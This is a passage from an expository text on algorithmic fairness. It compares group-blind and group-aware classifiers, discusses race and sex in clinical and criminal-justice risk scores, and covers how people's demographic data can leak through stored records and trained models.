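In the lending example, the learner starts with no penalty on the gap in true-positive rates and approves only high-signal applicants, which gives A the higher rate. The penalty on A's advantage then rises. At a penalty of 0.3, ten points of gap count as much as three points of error. A repayer in B then has three times the original weight, and a repayer in A has about a third of it. Above 0.44, the weight on A's repayers becomes negative, so the method relabels them as people to refuse. At about 1.1, the bonus for approving B's low-signal repayers outweighs all the extra defaults, and the learner switches to approving everyone.

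No group-blind rule can do better here. If the bank approves a share $h$ of high-signal applicants and a share $l$ of low-signal ones, the true-positive rates are

$$0.727h+0.273l \;\text{ in A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6h+0.4l \;\text{ in B.}$$

These are equal only when $h=l$, which means treating high and low signals alike. The best such rule accepts everyone, including the 410 defaulters, so its error rate is 41 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for the group-aware rule. If we allow a five-point gap, the method returns a mixture that accepts everyone about 61 percent of the time and only people with high signals otherwise. This lowers the error rate to 35.5 percent, while group thresholds with the same tolerance have an error rate of 26.1 percent.

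### Why group thresholds are at least as accurate

Lipton and colleagues call methods of this kind "disparate learning processes" and argue against them. Their main theorem is that a group-blind classifier is never more accurate than group thresholds that approve the same share of each group as it does.

The thresholds approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, so a group-blind classifier that approves equally many but not the same people must replace some of them with people whom the thresholds refuse. Let $d^*$ be the decision under the thresholds, $d$ the group-blind decision, and $p$ the probability of repayment given all the features and the group. Within each group, the thresholds' advantage is proportional to

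$$\mathbb{E}[p\mid d^*=1,\,d=0]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid d^*=0,\,d=1]$$

The first term is an average over people above the group's threshold and the second over people below it, so the difference can't be negative. The two rules are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions. The result also holds with a "do no harm" condition, under which anyone in the disadvantaged group who would get a positive decision without the fairness requirement must still get one.

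The theorem concerns approval rates, and Lipton and colleagues say it does not directly cover equal opportunity. Under any fairness measure, the best group-aware rule is still at least as accurate as the best group-blind rule, because group-aware rules include those that ignore the attribute. But the difference in accuracy may be small, and in some cases it is zero.

One such case is when the other features fully reveal the attribute. If some calculation $g$ recovers the group from the features, so that $a=g(x)$, then any group-aware rule $f(x,a)$ equals $f(x,g(x))$, which doesn't take the attribute as an input. A flexible enough learner will find this rule, because it is the most accurate way to meet the requirement. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) describes the same limiting case for models that predict a number instead of a category. The best group-blind model implicitly infers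 the group, and it is identical to the group-aware model when the features determine the group.

Lipton and colleagues think the rewritten rule should be just as legally suspect as the original, since it treats people exactly the same way. They also point out that training-only methods create a bad incentive, because developers can improve them by adding features that predict group membership but are unrelated to the outcome.

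### When hair length stands in for sex

Complete encoding is rare, and partial encoding has a different problem. Lipton and colleagues illustrated it with 2,000 invented job candidates, half of them women on average, using 70 percent of the records for training and the rest for testing. Women had about 5 years of work experience on average and men about 11. Past hiring depended only on experience. The chance of being hired passed 50 percent at just over 10 years and was close to 99 percent at 12. The records also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring but was longer for women. (The formulas as printed give men the longer hair, contrary to the text.)

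An ordinary classifier trained on these records hired by experience and so selected far more men. Lipton and colleagues applied a method by Zafar and colleagues that uses the attribute only in training, to limit its correlation with the classifier's score. This nearly equalized the hiring rates, with the women's rate at 105 percent of the men's. But the classifier could raise the women's rate only by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

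The women who lost out were among the most qualified in the group the method was meant to help. Group thresholds could not have caused this, because they don't change the order of candidates within a group. Few employers would give a classifier data on hair length, but any feature that correlates with sex can have the same effect.

### Results on real data

Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other features only weakly predicted sex. A model using them to predict sex ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

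Without a fairness requirement, the classifier admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. The training-only method raised this to 77.6 percent but could not raise it further. It changed the decisions for 43 students from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. At the same accuracy, group thresholds reached 78.3 percent, which is only slightly higher, but they could also reach nearly 100 percent by losing less than one additional percentage point of accuracy.

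The differences were larger on some of the five public datasets Lipton and colleagues tried. In the table, "parity" is the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's rate. The last column shows the parity that group thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the training-only method.

| Dataset (attribute) | Accuracy: no requirement / training-only | Parity: no requirement / training-only | Parity: group thresholds |
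|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 85% / 85% | 31% / 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing (marital status) | 89% / 89% | 82% / 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default (sex) | 82% / 74% | 88% / 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee turnover (marital status) | 87% / 86% | 65% / 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer turnover (marital status) | 80% / 79% | 49% / 84% | 100.2% |

These figures make group-blindness look worse than it is. On the credit data, the training-only method was eight points less accurate than the starting classifier and had slightly worse parity, even though both were group-blind. The method by Zafar and colleagues limits a correlation because that is easier to optimize than approval rates, and the approximation evidently failed here. A fair test would compare group thresholds with the best possible group-blind classifier.

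### The best group-blind rule

Several recent papers derive that classifier. Yang and colleagues showed that it adjusts each person's threshold according to how likely they are to belong to each group, judging by their other features. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, set out the group-blind and group-aware rules side by side. For demographic parity, when group A has the higher approval rate, the best group-blind rule approves an applicant if

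$$p(x) > c+\lambda\,\big(g(x)-\bar g\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of repayment given the features, $c$ is the ordinary threshold, $g(x)$ is the chance that the applicant belongs to A, $\bar g$ is A's share of all applicants, and $\lambda$ is the price of the gap. The group-aware rule has the same form, but it uses the repayment probability for the applicant's actual group, and $g$ is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B.

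Suppose $c$ is 50 percent, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and A makes up 80 percent of applicants. The group-aware thresholds are then 54 percent for A and 34 percent for B. The group-blind rule sets a threshold of 53 percent for someone whose features suggest a 95 percent chance of belonging to A, and 40 percent for someone with a 30 percent chance, regardless of their actual group. For equal opportunity, the adjustment also grows with the applicant's chance of repaying, and it uses the probability of belonging to A among people who repay.

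A group-blind lender therefore has two disadvantages. Its estimate of repayment can be less accurate, and its adjustment reaches the intended group only as well as the features identify it. Adding a feature to the lending example shows how much the second point matters. Suppose the bank also knows whether each applicant has an account at a certain credit union, and that this reveals nothing more about repayment once the bank knows the group and the signal. The lowest error rate for a group-blind rule with equal true-positive rates then depends on how unevenly the account is spread:

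| Share with the account: A / B | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 41% |
| 40% / 60% | 32.1% |
| 10% / 90% | 26.9% |
| 0% / 100% | 26.4% |

Even a weak clue closes more than half the gap between group-blind and group-aware rules, and a strong one closes nearly all of it. But the accuracy comes from the same mechanism as in the hair-length simulation. In the 10/90 case, the bank approves about 38 percent of low-signal applicants who have the account. About 15 of those approved are in A and have a 30 percent chance of repaying. The bank refuses all ten of B's low-signal applicants without the account, though each has a 60 percent chance of repaying.

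### How much group-blindness costs

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, measured the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity, using simulated data with five features. Because they knew the data's true probabilities, they could calculate the lowest possible error rate and compare it with that of a classifier trained on limited data.

| Largest gap allowed in true-positive rates | Group-blind: best possible / trained | Group-aware: best possible / trained |
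|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 26.3% / 31.2% | 16.1% / 18.3% |
| 20 points | 21.7% / 25.3% | 15.5% / 17.0% |

With the stricter limit, the best group-blind rule had an error rate 10.2 percentage points higher than the best group-aware rule. The difference was still 6.2 points with the looser limit, so part of it probably arises because group membership helps predict the outcome, and would exist without any fairness requirement.

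The trained group-blind classifier also fell further short of its own ideal than the group-aware one did, by 4.9 points against 2.2 under the stricter limit. Hou and Zhang's theory explains this difference. When the features carry little information about group membership, $g(x)$ is close to $\bar g$ for everyone, so only a very large penalty can close the gap, and a large penalty magnifies any error in the estimated group probabilities. The penalty never needs to exceed 1 in the group-aware case, but in the group-blind case it can grow in inverse proportion to the allowed gap, so halving the allowed gap may double the penalty. If the limit is too strict for the amount of data, a group-blind classifier may be unable to make useful predictions.

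On real data, Hou and Zhang found no such loss of accuracy. They predicted whether people in the Adult census dataset earned more than $50,000, with sex as the attribute and a limit of four points on the gap. The group-blind version and the version that used sex in prediction both had an error rate of 15.1 percent. One likely reason is that the dataset records family relationships such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's sex. Another is that the fairness requirement was easy to meet, since raising the limit to ten points reduced the error rate by only 0.1 points in either version. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much group-blindness adds to the error caused by a fairness requirement.

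Yang and colleagues compared the two versions of each fair method, including the reductions method, on Adult and on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. For every method, the difference in performance between the versions was larger on COMPAS. The researchers suspect that group membership was harder to estimate there because the dataset is smaller. Their own group-blind methods usually balanced accuracy and fairness better than the reductions method.

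A credit study by Song and colleagues shows that using an attribute only in training can work well. They predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years, based on 150,000 consumer records, and used age in training to equalize results for people under 25 and everyone else. The gap in true-positive rates fell from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, while the cost-weighted error hardly changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399.

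This result has several limitations. Song and colleagues count default as the positive outcome, so they equalized the share of future defaulters that the model catches, and good borrowers under 25 may still be refused more often than older ones. People under 25 make up only 1.4 percent of the records, and just over 200 of them defaulted. The researchers also chose the penalty after seeing the results they report. At about twice that penalty, the gap grew to 48.9 points. The study has no group-aware version, so it can't show how much performance the model lost by being group-blind.

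### Why developers may still prefer it

The main argument for training-only use is that it limits who has to disclose the attribute. A lender could collect it once, from past borrowers who agree to provide it, and never ask new applicants. Loan officers would not see an applicant's attribute, so they could not act on it. If the lender's other features already predict group membership well, leaving the attribute out of prediction may reduce accuracy very little.

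Using the attribute only in training offers less protection against attribute inference. The best group-blind rule effectively estimates each applicant's group and adjusts the threshold to match, so someone who declined to state their ethnicity may still get a decision based on a guess about it. If the guess is wrong, they are disadvantaged by an adjustment meant for another group.

The law prevents some developers from using a demographic attribute in prediction. Hou and Zhang give the example of US college admissions, where the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in 2023. Lazri and colleagues note that US lenders generally may not ask for or consider an applicant's race, but must still be able to show that they do not discriminate. Lipton and colleagues criticize training-only methods, but say that these methods fit the reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case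 about a promotion exam for firefighters. The ruling left employers room to consider fairness while designing a test.

Where the law allows a choice, Lipton and colleagues prefer open thresholds, partly because people can debate them. A policymaker can judge whether a 54 percent threshold for one group and a 34 percent threshold for another is acceptable, but would find it much harder to tell how a training penalty of 0.2 will affect any particular applicant. Training-only methods also change the score itself, so it may no longer estimate the probability of repayment. A lender that also uses the score to set interest rates would then need a second model.

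Training-only use can also be difficult to organize. According to Lazri and colleagues, banks commonly let a compliance team handle demographic attributes and keep them from the team that builds the models. The model builders are also not supposed to be able to infer the attributes from other features. They therefore can't run the reductions method themselves, because they would need the attribute in every round to calculate the weights and measure the gaps.

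## Who gains and who loses when race or sex is included

Banks keep race away from the people who build their models, but doctors have openly used it for decades in standard formulas that estimate quantities such as kidney function. Doctors compare the estimate with a cutoff, so the formulas work much like a score with a threshold. In the last few years, US medical organizations have removed race from several of these formulas, and researchers have counted the patients whose diagnoses would change.

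### Kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly means giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard US equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by about 1.16 for black patients, because black participants in the studies behind it had more creatinine on average than other people with the same measured kidney function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the usual explanation, that black Americans have more muscle, as a conjecture.

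A higher estimate of kidney function means healthier kidneys. Under an equation that included race, blood results that gave other patients an estimate of 55, below the diagnostic cutoff of 60, gave a black patient of the same age and sex about 64. Critics argue that this delayed black patients' diagnoses and access to transplants. A task force of US kidney organizations recommended a new equation from 2021 that leaves race out.

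The table compares four equations with direct measurements from 4,050 people, 579 of them black. The figures are median errors in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Same equation without the race factor | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
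| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Some hospitals dropped the race factor, which replaced one error for black patients with a larger one in the other direction. Refitting the equation without race spreads the error over both groups. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gives the best results without race. Its level depends much less on whatever makes creatinine differ between the groups.

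*National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (2022) used health surveys of 44,360 people to estimate how the 2021 creatinine equation would change recommended care nationwide.

| Recommended care | Black adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 gain one | 5.51 million lose one |
| Stage of disease | 584,000 move to a more advanced stage | 4.59 million move to a less advanced stage |
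| Eligibility to donate a kidney | 246,000 lose it | 3.96 million gain it |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 41,800 gain one | 75,800 lose one |
| Reduced doses of medication | 222,000 need them | 1.47 million no longer do |

It is hard to say who gains and who loses when race is removed from kidney-function tests. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* forecasts that lower estimates of kidney function will give newly diagnosed black patients earlier specialist care, transplant evaluation and insurance coverage. But a lower estimate can also stop someone from donating a kidney to a relative, or lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug.

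Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation by arguing that it led to the same treatment for black and other patients with the same measured kidney function. The direct measurements partly support this. The old equation overestimated black patients' kidney function by about 3 units more than other patients', but the 2021 creatinine equation has a gap of about 7.5 units in the opposite direction, so by this measure it treats the groups less equally than the equation it replaced. With cystatin C, the gap is about 3 units, similar in size to the old one.

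Later health records have not shown which classification was better. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* found that the 2021 equation raised the share of black adults below the cutoff of 60 from 7.1 to 9.9 percent and lowered the share of everyone else from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. The people it reclassified had complications about as often as people in neighboring categories who were not reclassified.

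### Lung function

Doctors test lungs by having the patient blow into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out and how fast. They compare the result with what they expect from a healthy nonsmoker of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 reference equations also took race into account and gave lower expected values for black and Asian patients. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations instead.

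Suppose a black patient blows out 2.4 liters. If the race-based expectation is 2.9 liters, the patient reaches 83 percent of it, which doctors usually consider normal. If the race-neutral expectation is 3.2 liters, the same breath is 75 percent of it, and a veteran with that result could qualify for the lowest disability rating for lung disease.

Switching from race-specific to race-neutral equations for lung function could change whether about 12.5 million people in the United States count as having impaired breathing. The largest change concerns people who blow out too little air although nothing obstructs the flow. The number of such cases would rise by 141 percent (2.34 million) among black people and fall by 69 percent (5.37 million) among white people. Hospital patients show the same pattern. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, which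 covered 8,431 patients, the share of black patients classified as having restricted lungs rose from 26.8 to 37.5 percent, and no black patient went from restricted to normal.

Whether a worse result helps or harms the patient depends on what it is for:

- **Disability pay.** Black veterans could receive about $1.1 billion more a year, and white veterans about $0.5 billion less.
- **Jobs.** About 754,000 black adults could fail the lung standard for firefighters, while 1.27 million white adults could newly pass it. Most of these people will never apply.
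- **Transplants.** On the US waiting list of 2020, black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, which meant waiting about four days less. White and Hispanic candidates would have moved down four places and waited about one day more.
- **Surgery.** Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from black patients. That spares some people a dangerous operation and denies others a possible cure.

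The two sets of equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital visits and death. One common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen person who falls ill has a worse test result than one who doesn't. Switching equations changed this probability by no more than about 0.01 for any outcome. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* likewise found no advantage for race-based equations in explaining breathlessness or lung damage on scans.

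But this measure averages over every possible cutoff, and doctors use only one or two. At the usual cutoff, the race-neutral equations flagged more black patients who were ill or later became ill, but also more who were not. They flagged fewer of both among white and Hispanic patients. The choice of equation can therefore still do harm when accuracy is equal, and it has to rest on which mistakes are worse.

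### Cancer risk and incomplete family histories

Including race can also correct for poor records. Doctors ask about relatives with cancer to decide whom to screen, but the answers are less complete for some groups. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found significant differences by sex, race, ethnicity and language in the records of 522,105 primary care patients. If a doctor never asked, or the patient didn't know, an empty field is weak evidence that the patient has no family history of cancer.

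Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this with data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from the southeastern United States, 69 percent of them black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a relative with colorectal cancer (5.9 versus 8.4 percent) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2 versus 4.4 percent). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years.

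Zink and colleagues built two models with the same medical and lifestyle factors. One was race-blind, and the other included race and let the weight of family history differ by race. In the race-blind model, a known family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the race-adjusted model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for black participants, for whom it predicted almost nothing. Black participants without a known family history had 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants.

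The race-blind model underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. If a clinic offered screening to the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1 percent of those selected would be black under the race-blind model and 74.4 percent under the race-adjusted one. Race adjustment would therefore shift 83 of every 1,000 places from white to black participants. Here it moved black participants into higher risk categories, whereas critics often worry that it will push black patients into lower ones.

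Missing answers alone probably can't explain the result. Suppose a family history multiplies everyone's risk by about 1.74, the estimate for white participants in a simpler model, and everyone who reports one is right. Even if a tenth of the black participants without a reported history had one, those who reported one would still have about 1.6 times the risk of the rest. Mistaken reports, or a real difference in what causes the disease, must also weaken the link between reported history and disease. Zink and colleagues accept that other effects may contribute, and found similar results after adding education, income and insurance to the models. The cause matters less for prediction, because the race-blind model is miscalibrated either way. It matters for the remedy because better interviews would fix only the part that comes from missing answers.

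### Sex in scores for reoffending

If a court's risk score ignores sex, it overstates the risk for women, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses this case to argue that leaving out an attribute can be unfair.

Suppose 400 men and 100 women have identical records, and 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women would reoffend. A sex-blind score gives all of them a risk of 42 percent. A court that detains anyone above 40 percent would detain all 500, including the 100 women, whose 30 percent risk is well below the cutoff. If the score included sex, the court would release the women and still detain the men. But if the cutoff were 43 percent, the court would release everyone under the sex-blind score, and adding sex would lead it to detain the 400 men.

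The men could fairly complain that most of them would not have reoffended either, and that they are being penalized for what other men do. The same objection applies to every statistical score, since a score based on prior arrests also judges people by what others with the same record did. Sex differs from prior arrests mainly in that nobody chose it. Sex also adds information in this case, whereas race did not improve predictions of violent crime in the Broward County data.

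### Race as a stand-in for something else

Race has "long been inappropriately used as a proxy for biological traits", the physician Rohan Khazanchi says in Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments*. Racial categories are social, and people within them differ enormously. Under the 2009 equation, recording a patient as black rather than white changes the kidney estimate by 16 percent, and neither choice is obviously correct for a patient with one black and one white parent.

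Race may also stand in for circumstances such as poverty or polluted air, in which case adjusting for race can hide the harm they cause. This is the main argument against the 2012 lung equations. Their developers used healthy nonsmokers of each race as the standard. If the black nonsmokers had grown up with dirtier air and worse medical care, some would have had mild lung damage, and the equations would have treated that damage as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, which is hard to reconcile with race-specific standards of normal.

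Adjusting for race or sex can preserve past under-treatment. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but doctors diagnose only half of the cases in one. A model that predicts diagnoses and uses each patient's group will estimate that this group is half as ill, and a hospital that uses the model will offer that group less care. A group-blind model would still be wrong, but it would spread the error across both groups.

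The usual reply is that removing race doesn't remove the differences it stood for. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes developers' worry that models without race could be less accurate for everyone, especially minority patients. When the underlying factor can be measured, as with cystatin C for kidney function, both sides can get much of what they want. Often no such measurement exists. Zink and colleagues added questions about income and schooling, but these did not make race redundant.

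The case for including race depends largely on whether researchers can check the model against an independent outcome. They can check a kidney equation against direct measurements and a cancer model against cancer registries, and in both cases leaving race out produced detectable errors. A reference equation for lung function defines what is normal, so a good fit to healthy people of each race does little to justify including race. The case seems weaker there, and weakest when the outcome is itself a record of who received care.

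### How much a better estimate is worth

A more accurate risk estimate helps a patient only if it changes a decision, and the decisions that change are often the ones that matter least to patients. Suppose screening is worth its costs and risks for anyone with more than a 1.4 percent chance of cancer. A race-blind model puts a patient's risk at 1.3 percent, so the clinic doesn't offer screening. A race-adjusted model gives the correct figure of 1.5 percent, so the clinic offers it. Of every 1,000 such patients, 15 will develop cancer, only one more than the 14 at which the benefits of screening would equal its costs and risks. The net benefit of screening all 1,000 is therefore about the same as that of screening one additional person who has the disease. A patient with a 4 percent risk, who has much more to gain, is screened under either model.

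Large numbers of reclassified patients can therefore exaggerate the medical stakes. This argument fails when the estimate is far off, or when crossing the cutoff itself brings something valuable. A veteran who just crosses a disability threshold gets the full payment. Black veterans who would benefit from race-neutral lung equations each stand to gain between $1,991 and $27,600 a year.

### What people get in return for disclosing

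Some patients who state their race or sex on a form get a worse prediction as a result, though they presumably expect a better one. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to detect sleep apnea in 1,152 patients, with and without sex and age group as inputs. Including sex and age group lowered the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4 to 19.4 percent. The rate fell from 38.1 to 26.8 percent for women under 30, but rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30.

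This can happen when a linear model adds one correction for sex and another for age. In an example by Suriyakumar and colleagues, all 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. Without group information, the best model predicts that nobody is ill and makes 50 mistakes. With the two corrections, the best model makes only 24 mistakes, but it wrongly classifies every young woman as ill, whereas the model without group information classified all of them correctly.

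Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions to rule this out. Let $R_g(h_g)$ be the error rate for group $g$ when its members report their group truthfully, $R_g(h_0)$ their error rate under a model that doesn't use the attribute, and $R_g(h_{g'})$ their error rate if they claim to belong to another group $g'$. For every group, the model should satisfy

$$R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_{g'})\;\text{ for all other groups } g'$$

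so that no group gets more accurate predictions by withholding its answer or by lying. Testing both conditions takes only one additional model.

Common clinical models often fail the test. Suriyakumar and colleagues added group attributes to a standard model in the usual way on six medical datasets. On four of them, the model made significantly more errors for at least one group than the conditions allow. They also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury in a case study.

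| Group | Error without race and sex | Error with race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% |
| Other women | 27.0% | 20.4% |
| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% |
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% |
| Other men | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Black men and men in the "other" racial category would have been better off with a classifier that did not use race or sex. Men in the "other" category could also have cut their error rate by 5.6 percentage points by reporting a different race. Black women benefited slightly from the inclusion of these attributes, but their predictions remained worse than a coin toss. Training a separate model only on Black women's data, as with decoupled classifiers, lowered their error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

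The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the test data included only a fifth of the patients, about 413 people across six groups, and the paper's text gives a somewhat different range of gains from its table. Any hospital that ran the test would face the same uncertainty.

When including the attribute doesn't help a group, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving that group the predictions of the model that ignores it. The hospital would still need to record race for some patients to audit the model. The researchers recommend telling patients when their race is recorded only for auditing.

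### Letting people opt in

A developer can also let each person choose whether to disclose the attribute. Joren and colleagues (2023) propose "participatory systems", which let people opt in to personalization when they receive a prediction. Someone who declines gets a prediction that doesn't use the attribute. In the kidney-injury example, a black man who knew the figures in the table would not disclose his race, and a white man probably would. This gives the developer a reason to make disclosure worthwhile, because otherwise people will refuse.

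This works well in medicine, where the patient and the hospital both want the right answer, but less well when people want a particular decision. In the lending example, the most accurate group-aware rule meets both conditions above, since neither group would get more accurate predictions by withholding or misreporting its membership. But an applicant from A with a low signal wants a loan, not an accurate prediction of default. If the bank takes people at their word, he can get the loan by claiming to belong to B.

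People can also reveal their group by not disclosing it. Suppose the bank can verify group membership but makes disclosure optional. All 100 low-signal applicants in B have a reason to disclose, because doing so gets them a loan. Once they all have, the bank knows that the 400 low-signal applicants who didn't disclose belong to A.

### Equal questions, few questions and equal accuracy

Opting in also means that some people reveal more than others. Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2020), in *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs*, asked whether a classifier could avoid this and still be fair in its results. They considered three requirements:

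- **Equal disclosure.** Everyone reveals the same information, or at least the same amount.
- **Minimal disclosure.** Nobody answers a question if the classifier would be just as accurate for that person without it.
- **Equal accuracy.** The classifier is equally likely to be right about every individual, which is a much stricter demand than equal accuracy across groups.

A proof using a dataset of four people and two questions shows that the best possible classifier can't always meet all three. The last three columns show how likely the best guess is to be right, given only the answers to the questions asked.

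| Person | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | True label | Question 1 only | Question 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | negative | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | negative | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | positive | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | negative | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

For instance, three people answer 0 to the first question, and two of them are negative. The best guess for anyone with that answer is "negative", which is right two times out of three.

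If the classifier asks everyone only the first question, it is certain about person 4 and unsure about the rest. If it asks only the second, it is certain about persons 1 and 2 and has to toss a coin for the others. Asking both makes it certain about everyone, but then persons 1 and 2 have answered the first question for nothing, and person 4 the second. Asking each person one question of the classifier's choice doesn't help either. Person 3 can get an accuracy of only 2/3 or 1/2, while person 4 can't get 2/3 and persons 1 and 2 can't get 1/2, so no value is available to all four. (Asking nothing and calling everybody negative would be equally accurate for all, but Rastegarpanah and colleagues exclude this as trivial.)

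A worse classifier can satisfy all three requirements. Rastegarpanah and colleagues describe one that uses the answers to both questions but is designed to misclassify people a fifth of the time. It is 80 percent accurate for everyone and would be less accurate for each person if it had fewer answers, so every question is necessary. Yet it gives nobody more privacy than the classifier that used both answers and was always right. This is a reason to doubt that the three requirements, taken literally, describe what people want.

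Rastegarpanah and colleagues also checked 18 public datasets, including census and medical data, and found the conflict in all of them. Their setup made the conflict easy to find, because it required exactly equal accuracy for every individual and treated each dataset as the entire population. With enough questions about each person, many records become unique, and the best classifier can be certain about those people by looking them up. The results don't show how severe the conflict would be for a lender that wanted only roughly equal accuracy between groups.

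The lending example suggests a milder version. The most accurate group-aware rule approves everyone with a high signal, so the bank needs to know the group of only the 500 applicants with a low signal. Asking only them would halve the sensitive data it collects without changing any decisions. But they would have to reveal something that the others could keep private, and they would know from the question that the bank already had doubts about them.

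## How demographic data leaks through storage, models and decisions

Once applicants have told a bank their demographic group, the bank stores the answers, trains a model on them and uses them to make decisions. Other people can learn an applicant's group at each of these stages, but how much they need to know beforehand varies. A thief who copies the bank's records doesn't need to know anything about the applicants. Someone who infers the group from a loan decision may need to know most of the applicant's credit file, but doesn't have to break into anything.

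### Stored records

Theft exposes everyone in a database at once, usually with their names and addresses. Reuse requires no break-in, because the organization that holds the data, or a government with power over that organization, decides to use it for something else. In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army 1940 census counts of people of Japanese descent in small areas, and the army used them to help remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The counts did harm without naming anyone because the army was targeting a whole group.

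Published statistics can also expose individual records. Each count limits what the underlying records can be, and enough counts together may leave only one possibility. Suppose one table shows that exactly one resident over 60 on a block has a disability, and another shows that no woman over 60 there has one. A neighbor who knows of only one man over 60 on the block learns that he has a disability. According to Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, a 2018 Census Bureau study showed that such reconstruction attacks work in practice, which was part of the bureau's reason for adopting differential privacy in later releases.

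People who expect an organization to misuse their answers can leave the question blank or lie, which leaves the organization with worse data for its audits. How much they mind depends on what they get in return. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to choose between fairness, accuracy and privacy in automated decisions about prison sentences, mortgages, hiring or medical insurance. Each participant considered one setting and chose among four options, from strong protection of one goal to strong protection of the other, with no neutral answer.

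Most people preferred accuracy to fairness in every setting, from 68 percent in hiring to 80 percent in prison sentencing. Their choices between fairness and privacy varied more by setting. The privacy risk was that an employee could find out whether a person's sensitive data had helped train the system. In hiring, 76 percent accepted more of this risk in exchange for fairer decisions, as did 63 percent in prison sentencing. A majority chose privacy and accepted more bias for mortgages (60 percent) and insurance.

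These answers are a weak guide to policy. Only about 100 people answered each question, so a 60 percent majority could be close to an even split. The sensitive information was a criminal record in hiring but membership of a minority group in mortgages, so the setting may not explain the difference in answers. The hiring question's example of bias was a program that favored brunettes, which probably bothers people less than racial bias. Many participants also regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one, so a choice between fairness and accuracy is hard to interpret.

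Before hearing about any trade-offs, 46 percent of people asked about mortgages found automated decisions acceptable, compared with 73 percent for human decisions.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Strobel and Shokri (2022) explain in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a bank can still leak information through the finished model even if it secures its records and encrypts the whole training process.

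In the usual form of membership inference, the observer has a person's full record, including the true outcome, and can see the model's score for that person. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the observer concludes that the record was used in training if the error is below some cutoff. Researchers measure the risk by averaging the share of training records and the share of other records that the observer identifies correctly, which gives 50 percent for random guessing.

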